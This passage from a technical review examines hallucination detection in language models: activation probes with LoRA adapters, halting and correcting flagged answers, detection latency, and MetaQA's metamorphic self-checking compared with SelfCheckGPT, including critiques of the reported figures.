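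loss = (1 − ω) × token loss + ω × span-maximum loss

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts weight from the token loss to the span-maximum loss. The token loss gives the probe a steady signal at the start, and the span-maximum loss later concentrates the probe's scores on the most informative token in each span. Within the token loss, tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens, so that the other tokens don't dominate it.

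By the end of training, when ω is 1, the loss ignores every token outside an entity. The tests on long answers also ignore these tokens, because they take the highest token score in each entity that Claude picked out and compute the AUC over those entities. A probe that also gives high scores to the words between entities would do just as well on these tests, but it would raise false alarms in use.

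### Adapters that change the model

A linear probe has to take the activations as they are. Obeso and colleagues also trained a version that adjusts them, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each weight matrix W of the model fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If the weight matrix W is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while the matrices B and A of a rank-16 adapter have 131,072 in total. Training the adapters in the layers before the probe makes the activations for false entities easier to tell apart from those for correct ones.

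But the model uses those activations to write, so the adapters also change its answers. To limit this, the researchers add a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty

The penalty can be the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the adapted and original models. If the original model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%, and the adapted model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, the divergence is 0.024. The other option is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on the training text, which doesn't directly compare the two models.

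The table shows the effects on Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
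| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The KL penalty lowers AUC by 0.004 and leaves the model about as good as before, so Obeso and colleagues recommend it. However, most of their experiments use the next-token penalty at λ = 0.01, and the 8B model trained that way lost about two-thirds of its comparisons with the original. The best AUCs therefore come from a setting that few operators would accept, though judging by the 8B results, the KL penalty would lower them only slightly.

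Some lightly penalised adapters unexpectedly led the model to express doubt about a wrong answer. With the probe on the last layer, Llama 3.3 70B named the wrong referee for a match, as the original model had, but added that it could not confirm the name. The researchers give only a few examples like this, so it's unclear how often it happens.

### Long answers and short ones

For the two Llama models, the researchers trained probes on about 25,000 mostly long answers from five models. They tested the probes on LongFact and on TriviaQA, where the only entity that counts is the answer.

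| Detector | 70B, LongFact: AUC | 70B, LongFact: recall at 10% false positives | 70B, TriviaQA: AUC | 8B, TriviaQA: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.30 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.30 | 0.842 | 0.938 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.39 | 0.810 | 0.910 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.65 | 0.948 | 0.918 |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 0.72 | 0.983 | 0.965 |

On long answers, both probes far outperform the other methods. Results were similar on three other models with only 2,000 labelled answers each, where linear probes reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85 and LoRA probes reached 0.87 to 0.89. On short answers the lead is less consistent, and for the 8B model plain token entropy beats the linear probe. The TriviaQA scores overstate how well every method works, because the test includes only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

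Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage in the long-form test. To score an entity, the software samples ten continuations of the text before it and clusters them by meaning. After "In her later years, she", a model can continue with many different true facts, so widely varying meanings may not indicate an error. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which reuses the LongFact++ annotations, counts a median of 14 labelled entities in each answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and scoring them all would take 140 continuations. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, by Han, Band and colleagues, tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and found a lightweight probe comparable to methods that need many samples. This result supports using probes on long answers, but it also suggests that the gap between 0.714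 and 0.905 overstates their advantage.

Labelling errors also cast doubt on the LoRA probe's AUC of 0.905. If 30 of every 100 entities are false and Claude makes the same errors as in the Wikipedia test, it would label those 30 as hallucinations, along with 11 of the 70 correct ones. If those 11 errors were random, even a perfect detector would appear to have an AUC of only 0.87, by the formula in section 2. For the probe to score higher, Claude must be more accurate on real answers, a much larger share of the entities must be false, or the probe must have learned some of Claude's mistakes. The researchers suspect that real answers are harder to check than Wikipedia passages, which makes the last explanation quite plausible. For example, the probe may give a high score to a real but obscure name, and Claude may label the same name "impossible to verify".

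Asking the model directly worked much less well. When Obeso and colleagues had the two Llama models judge sentences from their own long answers, the AUC was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. Training the models for this task helped only a little.

Long answers are expensive to label, so it would be convenient to train on short ones. This turned out to be a poor substitute. On LongFact, linear probes trained only on TriviaQA stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long answers, however many examples they had. In the other direction the loss was under 0.05. A short answer contains one claim, whereas in a long one the probe has to recognise the false detail among many correct ones. (Section 8 covers the tests on medical and mathematical questions.)

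### Reading another model's text

A probe can also check text written by another model, by scoring the activations that the text produces in the probe's own model. Obeso and colleagues tried this with LoRA probes on five models. Each probe's AUC on other models' answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better, perhaps because larger models encode more knowledge, although these probes also had larger adapters. Answers from smaller models were easier to check.

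Customers of a closed model can use a probe without access to its activations by running each answer through an open model and probing that model's activations instead. They also have to pay to run the open model.

The reading model did not write the answer, so its activations can't record any uncertainty that the writing model did not put into words. If the probe does almost as well without that information, most of its signal must come from the text and from what the reading model has learned about the world. This fits the finding by Luo and colleagues that some probes respond to the answer alone, and it weakens the popular claim that such probes reveal a model's hidden knowledge of its own errors.

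### Halting an answer

Obeso and colleagues also used the scores from LoRA probes with the KL penalty to stop answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the software cut off the answer and replaced it with "I don't know" or something similar.

For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The table shows the results for all five models, converted to answers per 100 questions.

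| Model | Correct, without halting | Correct, with halting | Wrong, without halting | Wrong, with halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

Halting removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers and 46% to 71% of the correct ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, it removed about four wrong answers for every correct one. This is worthwhile if wrong answers do real harm, but the user gets an answer to fewer than one question in five, and half of those answers are still wrong.

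In this test, the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in effect has a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 55%, much worse than on LongFact. SimpleQA's questions are hard, so the probe may give high scores even to correct answers. The software also halts on a high score anywhere in the answer, including the words between entities, which the LongFact test leaves out. A higher threshold would let through more answers, both correct and wrong.

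Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes are not reliable enough for production, because they lose about half the correct answers and recall is roughly 70% at a 10% false positive rate. At that false positive rate, an answer with 14 correct entities would have a 77% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent.

### Correcting instead of halting

If a model stops writing a biography because one date is doubtful, the reader loses the rest of it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the AI interpretability company Goodfire instead had Gemma 3 12B correct doubtful details in its responses to prompts from LongFact++.

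Their system uses two probes. One finds entities by predicting whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. The other uses the activations across a complete entity to estimate the probability that the entity is false. If this probability exceeds 0.7, the model re-evaluates the entity in a separate context and outputs a decision to keep, retract or correct it. The software can insert the result into the answer before the model continues.

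The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. In streaming use, 85% of its flags were right, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations. It had used entity boundaries marked by Gemini 2.5 Pro in validation, but relied on boundaries from the first probe in streaming use. The researchers had also trained the model further, which changed its activations. Of the caught hallucinations, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%, so it resolved about a third of all hallucinations.

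The complete system nevertheless reduced hallucinations by 58%. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 percentage points to the extra training, which rewarded good corrections and retractions, and 13 to the corrections themselves. The remaining 35 came from the inserted corrections' effect on later text. An early correction can prevent errors that would have built on the first, and it may make the model more cautious in general. Much of this effect doesn't depend on the extra training. According to Goodfire's shorter account, *Features as Rewards*, inserted corrections from the original model prevented 24.9% of hallucinations in this indirect way.

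The 58% reduction required sampling 32 possible corrections for each flagged entity, which takes time in a live conversation. Gemini also provided both the training labels and the final measurements, so the system may have scored better by learning Gemini's mistakes. Answers with inserted corrections contained 7% fewer entities, which accounts for a small part of the reduction. Still, the result suggests that a probe can be useful even if it misses nearly half of all hallucinations, provided that a flag leads to an attempted correction instead of ending the answer.

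### Errors that no single entity carries

Many false statements contain only real entities. If a model writes that a chemist was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year both exist, but the chemist may never have been a member. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational and consider them the main limitation of their approach.

Claude sometimes handled relational errors by labelling the whole phrase, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". This gives the probe some relational errors to learn from, but it makes it unclear what counts as an entity, and a token in the middle of such a phrase can't show whether the phrase will end up false. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), which trains non-linear probes for the same token-level task, also leaves detection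 beyond entities to future work.

Mistakes in reasoning are even harder to assign to a single token. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores whole reasoning steps instead, and separately scores whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong, because a sound step can build on an earlier error. The study reports over 87% accuracy for both scores, on data with more than 200,000 steps, of which over 40,000 contain hallucinations. If the test data have a similar mix, calling every step sound would be about 80% accurate, so the improvement on single steps is modest.

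### How long a flag takes

Two kinds of delay matter in streaming detection. The probe takes time to compute each score, and the model may write many false tokens before a score crosses the threshold.

Probes can add very little computing time. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe for 29 open models that reads three layers and scores each token for hallucination and for unsafe content. It runs inside SGLang and vLLM, two common programs for serving models. It added 0.18% to the time per token with one request at a time and 0.45% with 32 at once. At 50 tokens a second, both figures amount to less than a tenth of a millisecond per token.

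Detection was less impressive. On answers that the Ling-3.0-flash model had just written, SingProbe's average AUC over seven question sets was 0.727. It scored 0.735 on AA-Omniscience and 0.488 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which is no better than guessing. Its average on ready-made texts was 0.801, but these came from other data sets, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. All these figures use the highest token score to judge the whole answer. The report tests only on unsafe content, not on hallucinations, whether SingProbe finds the right tokens.

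The same kind of probe can slow generation considerably if the activations are copied inefficiently. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) tested ways to copy the activations of every layer out of vLLM. A simple method made each token take five to eight times as long, even at one request a second, because the model had to wait for each copy. A library designed for the task added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests a second.

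A probe that runs separately, so that the model never waits, can fall behind if it is too slow. *Undercurrent* (2026) tested this with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model needed for a token. The software could either slow the model down or skip about half of the activations. A probe that depends on one token, such as the "02" in "2002", could miss many errors if half of the activations were skipped.

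Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the other delay, the number of tokens between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. He used the marked hallucinations in RAGTruth. His detectors use the text and the model's token probabilities instead of activations. Some of them add up evidence with a rule called CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + evidence from token t)

S is a running total of the evidence from each token, and it cannot fall below zero. The evidence is positive if a token looks hallucinated and negative if it looks sound, and the alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3, five tokens give evidence of −0.5, −0.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, and the hallucination starts at the third token. Then S is 0, 0, 1.2, 2.1 and 3.6, and the alarm goes off at the fifth token, two tokens after the hallucination starts.

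Itkin set each detector to raise one false alarm per 100 non-hallucinated tokens on average. Under idealised assumptions, the shortest possible average delay in detecting a hallucination is the natural logarithm of that interval divided by the average evidence per hallucinated token. He estimated this evidence at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of ln 100 ÷ 3.5, or 1.3 tokens, but the detectors were much slower.

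| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination (tokens) | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 30.8 | 31% |
| Non-linear, each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest hallucinations. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even a delay of 11.5 tokens is slow, because the average hallucinated passage in this data is only about 11 tokens long, so the alarm tends to come after the passage has ended. The allowance for false alarms is also generous, at roughly one per sound answer, since RAGTruth's answers average about 120 tokens.

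Itkin suggests that probes on activations might separate the two kinds of token better, and the entity probes give some reason to think so. In the LongFact test, an entity counts as caught only if a score crosses the threshold within the entity, typically within five tokens. But the test counts false alarms only on entities, so to compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to run the entity probes on complete answers and count a false alarm on any token.

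## MetaQA, step by step

Unlike a probe, MetaQA needs only the text a model produces. Yang and colleagues presented it in June 2025 at FSE, a software engineering conference, and took its central idea from a technique for testing ordinary programs.

### Testing a program without knowing the right output

Engineers usually test a program by comparing its output with the correct output, but for many programs nobody has the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that no shorter route exists.

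Their solution is to run the program again on a related input and compare the two outputs. If every road is two-way, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives 34 km in one direction and 31 km in the other, at least one answer is wrong, although the engineer still doesn't know the right distance. The rule that the two distances must be equal is a metamorphic relation, which specifies how the output must change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way.

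If outputs violate a metamorphic relation, the program has an error, but outputs that satisfy it can still be wrong. For example, a correct program for the sine function satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x, but so does a faulty one that returns 0 for every x.

With language, even a broken relation is weaker evidence of an error. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations such as "a paraphrased input should give the same output". *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports that the models broke the relations in 18% of these tests on average. When the researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand, only about 62% were real errors. In other cases, the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or both outputs were acceptable.

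### From one answer to ten verdicts

MetaQA relies on two simple relations. If an answer is true, a rewording of it is also true, and its negation is false. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question in a short sentence, the base response.
2. The same model writes several rewordings and several negations of that sentence. Yang and colleagues call all of these mutations, and they recommend ten in total.
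3. The same model judges each mutation in a separate query and answers Yes (it is true), No or Not Sure.
4. The software converts the verdicts into points and averages them.

The first step keeps the later ones manageable, because a long answer contains many claims and has no single negation. However, MetaQA then checks only the short sentence. If the user also sees a longer answer, the later steps can't catch false details that appear only there.

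The prompt for the second step includes a worked example in which the answer is "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan." One rewording reorders the sentence as "The sport with the highest popularity in Japan is baseball", and one negation is "Baseball is not the most popular sport in Japan." The prompt also includes instructions not to add information and to watch out for double negations.

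The points depend on the type of mutation:

| Verdict | Points for a rewording | Points for a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Not Sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 1 | 0 |

With N rewordings and M negations, the hallucination score is:

score = (points for the rewordings + points for the negations) ÷ (N + M)

MetaQA flags the base response if the score is at or above a threshold, 0.5 by default.

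The negations do more than add extra questions. Suppose there are as many negations as rewordings and the model never answers Not Sure. If it accepts a share r of the rewordings and a share n of the negations, the formula becomes:

score = 0.5 + (n − r) ÷ 2

At the default threshold, MetaQA therefore flags an answer when the model accepts its negations at least as often as its rewordings. Including negations guards against a model that tends to agree with any statement. If MetaQA used only rewordings, a model that always answers Yes would give every answer a perfect score of 0. With negations included, r and n are both 1, so every answer scores 0.5 and is flagged.

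The same is true of a model that always says No or always says Not Sure. Because 0.5 is enough for a flag, MetaQA flags every answer from all three of these useless judges. With a slightly higher threshold, it would flag none of them. (Yang and colleagues discuss a legal question with a score of 1.0 and explain that the model accepted none of the mutations as fact. With equal numbers of rewordings and negations, that would give 0.5. A score of 1.0 requires the model to accept every negation.)

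### "Humans use about 10% of their brains"

One question in the experiment was what percentage of the brain a human typically uses. The model answered about 10%, which is a popular myth. SelfCheckGPT, which samples more answers and counts how many fail to support the first, gave a score of only 0.2 because most of the samples repeated the myth.

In MetaQA's printed example, all four verdicts on the rewordings are No, which gives 4 points. The five verdicts on the negations are Yes, No, Yes, Yes and Not Sure, which gives 3.5 points. The score should therefore be 7.5 ÷ 9, or 0.83.

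Yang and colleagues print 0.75 instead, which is 7.5 ÷ 10, so they may have left out a tenth verdict worth no points. With either score, MetaQA catches the error at the default threshold. But they also write that it would miss the error at a threshold of 0.8, and a score of 0.83 would catch it.

The example also shows how a mutation can go wrong. One of the negations, "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", repeats the myth in other words. The model correctly judged it false, but MetaQA treated the sentence as a negation, so the verdict scored 0 instead of 1. Yang and colleagues note this mistake and call it a double negation.

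One of the rewordings has a subtler fault because it begins with "The common estimate suggests", which turns a claim about brains into a claim about what people estimate. A careful judge could accept that claim as true, since the 10% figure is a common belief.

### Why a second question can catch a repeated error

Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't help detect an error that the model repeats. MetaQA has the model judge whether a given statement is true instead of coming up with a percentage. The model's training data probably contain many articles that state the 10% figure to debunk it, and these may influence such a judgment more than a direct answer.

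There is good evidence that models can recognise some facts they can't produce. For *The Future of Facts* (2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models consistently learned to verify these facts before they could state them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models also kept the ability to verify the original facts for longer than the ability to state them.

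Larger commercial models show a similar gap. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score half the time. When they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. For facts like these, asking the model to judge an answer separately provides information that the original answer doesn't.

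In that experiment, however, the researchers made up the false scores. MetaQA's task is harder, because the model has to reject an error it has just made. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with six models that answered medical questions about images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, even after the researchers allowed for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the model's own.

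If a judge accepts 12% of other models' wrong answers, as GPT-5.4 did with the invented scores, its odds of accepting one are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.14. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 means that it accepts 24% of its own wrong answers, and multiplying them by 8.5 means that it accepts 54%. These figures are rough because the two studies used different models and tasks, but the effect is large enough to turn a good judge into a poor one.

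Asking for ten verdicts doesn't solve this problem, because the verdicts are not independent. If each verdict had an independent 70% chance of being right, ten of them would catch 95% of wrong answers while flagging only 15% of correct ones. MetaQA's recall in the experiment was far lower, mostly between 30% and 80%. This suggests the model often makes the same mistake in all or most of its verdicts. If it treats a wrong answer as true, it will probably accept the rewordings and reject the negations, and the score will be close to 0.

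Outdated facts can cause a related problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on changed versions of the invented facts, the models gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones. If such a model gave an old answer, it would probably accept rewordings of that answer too.

### 1,582 questions and four models

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, 610 from HotpotQA and 155 from FreshQA. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and HotpotQA questions require the model to combine or compare several facts. FreshQA tests knowledge that changes over time and includes questions with false premises. The researchers used only FreshQA questions dated before 2023, since the models might not know about later events.

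To label the answers, the researchers first had a language model compare each one with the reference answers and flag those that a person needed to check. Two of the researchers then judged the flagged answers separately and disagreed on only 0.5%. If the model made a mistake on an answer it didn't flag, that mistake could remain in the labels.

While checking answers by hand, Yang and colleagues noticed that TruthfulQA's reference answers were often incomplete or out of date. They reviewed all 817 questions against sources such as government websites and updated the reference answers for 238 of them, or 29%. One of these questions asks for cities that get more rain than Seattle. The original references include Miami and Boston, and the researchers added others, including Dallas and Chicago. Without the update, an automatic check could have labelled "Chicago" a hallucination.

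The researchers published the result as TruthfulQA-Enhanced. It should produce better labels than the original, but detector scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. They found the gaps by checking certain models' replies, so the new references may cover correct answers from those models better than correct answers from others.

The table compares MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT at a threshold of 0.5. The figures are unweighted averages over the three question sets, so FreshQA's 155 questions count as much in total as TruthfulQA's 817.

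| Model | MetaQA: precision | MetaQA: recall | MetaQA: F1 | SelfCheckGPT: precision | SelfCheckGPT: recall | SelfCheckGPT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.584 | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.403 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.654 | 0.377 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.717 | 0.432 | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.376 | 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.615 | 0.328 | 0.427 | 0.521 | 0.147 | 0.229 |

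MetaQA had a higher F1 score than SelfCheckGPT in all 12 combinations of model and question set, mostly because its recall was higher. On GPT-4o, MetaQA detected about half of the hallucinations, while SelfCheckGPT detected fewer than a third.

The paper's abstract doesn't quite match its detailed results. For Mistral, the abstract gives average F1 scores of 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT, a larger gap than the detailed results show. It also gives MetaQA a lead in precision of at least 0.041 on every model, but in the detailed results SelfCheckGPT's precision is 0.039 higher on GPT-3.5. The detailed results also list a precision of 0.712, a recall of 0.259 and an F1 of 0.567 for Llama 3 on HotpotQA, which can't all be correct. If the precision and F1 are right, the recall should be about 0.47, which would raise Llama's average recall to about 0.50.

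The researchers' significance test has a similar problem. For F1, they report a p-value of 0.0000305, which is 2 ÷ 2¹⁶, the smallest value their test can give for 16 pairs of scores. There are only 12 combinations of model and question set, so they apparently counted the four averages as extra data. With 12 pairs, the p-value would be about 0.0005, so MetaQA's lead in F1 is still unlikely to be due to chance.

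### F1 and the share of wrong answers

On HotpotQA, three of the four models were wrong at least half the time, so flagging every answer as a hallucination is a strong F1 baseline.

| Model | Wrong answers | F1 from flagging everything | F1 of MetaQA | F1 of SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 0.44 | 0.658 | 0.556 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.71 | 0.717 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 0.67 | 0.567 | 0.478 |
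| Mistral 7B | 51% | 0.68 | 0.500 | 0.332 |

MetaQA's highest F1 on HotpotQA, 0.717 for GPT-3.5, is almost the same as the score from flagging every answer. MetaQA scores well below that baseline for Llama and Mistral, and is clearly ahead of it only for GPT-4o.

This doesn't mean that MetaQA is useless on the smaller models. The false positive rate gives a better idea of what it does, and it follows from precision, recall and the share p of answers that were wrong:

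false positive rate = recall × p × (1 − precision) ÷ (precision × (1 − p))

For Mistral on HotpotQA, MetaQA flagged 38% of the wrong answers and 14% of the correct ones, so it distinguishes them to some extent but misses most of the errors. SelfCheckGPT flagged 22% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

For GPT-3.5, MetaQA's higher false positive rate makes its lead over SelfCheckGPT doubtful. Out of 100 answers to HotpotQA questions, 55 were wrong. MetaQA caught about 40 of these but flagged 16 of the 45 correct answers. SelfCheckGPT caught about 33 and flagged only 6 correct ones. MetaQA has a slightly higher F1, but many users would prefer SelfCheckGPT's results. SelfCheckGPT might also have caught more errors with a lower threshold.

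The best evidence for MetaQA comes from GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, where 18% of the answers were wrong. MetaQA caught 46% of the wrong answers and SelfCheckGPT caught 22%, with similar false positive rates of 3.6% and 3.0%. MetaQA's F1 was 0.567, compared with 0.31 for flagging every answer. One would expect MetaQA's advantage to be largest on TruthfulQA, because models often repeat popular misconceptions when asked again.

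Yang and colleagues combined the results for all four models and looked at TruthfulQA's six largest categories separately. MetaQA did especially well in the law and "Confusion" categories. But even in "Confusion", it detected at most 43% of the hallucinations, with a precision of 70%.

Across thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7, MetaQA's F1 was 16% to 80% higher than SelfCheckGPT's. The choice of 0.5 as the threshold is therefore less likely to explain the overall result, but the paper does not report AUC.

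### What the comparison leaves out

The temperature setting may also have put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues write that they ran all models at a temperature of 0.1 in every experiment. Suppose a model gives Sydney a probability of 60% as Australia's capital, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10%. At a temperature of 1, four samples in ten would contradict the answer "Sydney". At 0.1, only about one in a thousand would, so SelfCheckGPT would have almost no contradictions to detect.

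They may not have used this setting for SelfCheckGPT. In preliminary tests, they found that it worked best at a temperature of 0.5. They give this as their reason for using a threshold of 0.5, apparently confusing the two settings. SelfCheckGPT also caught 59% of GPT-3.5's errors on HotpotQA, so the samples must have varied on that dataset, but it caught only 11% of the same model's errors on TruthfulQA. A fair comparison would run each method at its best temperature.

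More importantly, the experiment omits the simplest alternative to MetaQA, which is to ask the model once whether its base response is true. In the brain example, the model rejected every rewording for which a verdict is given, so it might well have rejected the original sentence too. If so, asking for a separate verdict would have been enough to catch the error, and the mutations added little except extra model calls. Without this comparison, the experiment can't show how much the rewordings and negations contribute.

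Self-evaluation came close to SelfCheckGPT in the OpenHalDet benchmark by Li and colleagues. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUC of 0.716, compared with 0.737 for the best variant of SelfCheckGPT and 0.760 for perplexity. A method that beats SelfCheckGPT may therefore have only a small lead over self-evaluation, or none. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2025), a different research team, did compare their metamorphic detector for database queries with self-evaluation, and they report that the detector did better. That is encouraging for metamorphic tests in general, but the result may not carry over to ordinary sentences, which have a much less rigid structure than database queries.

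The four models are also old, all dating from 2024, and newer ones may make different errors and judge them differently. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models more time to reason made them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. MetaQA's negations should partly cancel out such a bias. This is one reason to expect the method to hold up better than rewordings alone, though that prediction is unconfirmed.

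No independent test of MetaQA seems to have appeared since. OpenHalDet doesn't include it among its black-box detectors. A 2025 survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, only repeats the original result that MetaQA outperformed SelfCheckGPT. The evidence for MetaQA comes almost entirely from one experiment by its developers, with one main baseline.

### More mutations, higher temperatures and repeated runs

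Yang and colleagues tried different numbers of mutations with GPT-3.5, starting from two. As the number rose, MetaQA improved and its results fluctuated less, but each additional mutation helped less than the last. They settled on ten as a compromise between accuracy and cost. We would expect the gains to shrink if the verdicts on different mutations tend to agree.

MetaQA was also tested with GPT-3.5 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, on a random tenth of the questions, and did best at low temperatures. SelfCheckGPT needs a higher temperature because it depends on random variation between answers. MetaQA creates variation by changing the wording, so randomness in the mutations or verdicts only adds noise.

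Since MetaQA uses the model at every step, its results can change between runs. The researchers ran it three times with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The results were stable at thresholds up to 0.7, but precision varied more at higher ones. They attribute this to faulty mutations, which can lower the score of a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.8, three faulty negations out of ten mutations are enough to hide an error, even if the model judges every statement correctly. Three runs are too few to say much about rare failures, but the default threshold seems reasonable for keeping results stable.

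### Faulty negations

A faulty negation always moves the score in the wrong direction if the model judges it correctly. Suppose the base response is true, and one of the five negations contains a double negative that makes it true as well. The model answers Yes, which adds 1 point towards labelling the true response a hallucination. If the base response is false, the faulty negation is also false, so the model answers No and the response doesn't get the point it should have received.

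With ten mutations, each faulty negation shifts the score by 0.1. If the judge made no mistakes, up to four faulty negations would not change the result at the default threshold. Real judges do make mistakes, so one or two faulty negations may change it when the score is close to 0.5.

A second kind of faulty negation contradicts the answer but replaces it with another false claim. Suppose a model says that a 150-metre tower is 200 metres tall. "The tower is more than 200 metres tall" contradicts that answer but is also false, so a judge that knows the correct height rejects both statements. If all five negations have this fault, the score is 0.5 instead of 1. One of the printed negations in the brain example, which puts the figure at "more than 10%", has the same form and works only because the true figure is higher.

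MetaQA's second relation is reliable in only one direction. A statement that contradicts a true answer must be false, but a statement that contradicts a false answer is certain to be true only if it is an exact negation, such as "The tower is not 200 metres tall."

Software could check the mutations before the model judges them. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) requires a valid negation to be grammatical, to make clear what is being negated, and to apply to the whole statement. "More than 200 metres" does not meet the last criterion, because it keeps the claim that the tower is at least 200 metres tall.

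To check rewordings, *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a smaller model to estimate the probabilities that the original sentence implies the new one and that the new one implies the original. The lower of the two is the score. If they were 0.95 and 0.30, for example, the score would be 0.30 and the software would discard the rewording. Checking both directions matters because a rewording that leaves out a condition still follows from the original but no longer says the same thing.

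The same check could find supposed negations that only reword the original. "Humans use 10% of their brains" and "90% of their brains are unused" imply each other, so the second can't be a negation of the first. Yang and colleagues expect more accurate mutations to improve MetaQA considerably, but they did not test a filter. Adding one would require running another model or making more calls to the same one.

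### About fifteen times the tokens

MetaQA uses far more tokens than a plain answer. The table gives the average number per question.

| Model | Plain answer | MetaQA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 104 | 1,586 | 1,888 |
| GPT-3.5 | 101 | 1,604 | 1,813 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 1,821 | 2,491 |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 1,750 | 2,499 |

MetaQA's total is 14 to 16 times that of a plain answer and 12% to 30% below SelfCheckGPT's. (Yang and colleagues call the multiples "growth rates", but 1,583% for GPT-3.5 means 15.8 times the original number of tokens, not an increase of 1,583%.)

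With ten mutations, MetaQA needs about 12 calls to the model after the base response: one to write the rewordings, one to write the negations and ten for the verdicts. The software can run the ten verdicts at the same time, but only after the model has written the mutations. Even with unlimited computing power, the user must still wait for two more rounds of calls after the answer is complete. Yang and colleagues leave using MetaQA in real-time applications to future work.

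## Other metamorphic tests and the errors they miss

MetaQA varies the wording of an answer. Other metamorphic tests vary the question, or compare the model's statements with a document or a database of facts. The relation a test checks determines which errors it can catch.

### One question by several routes

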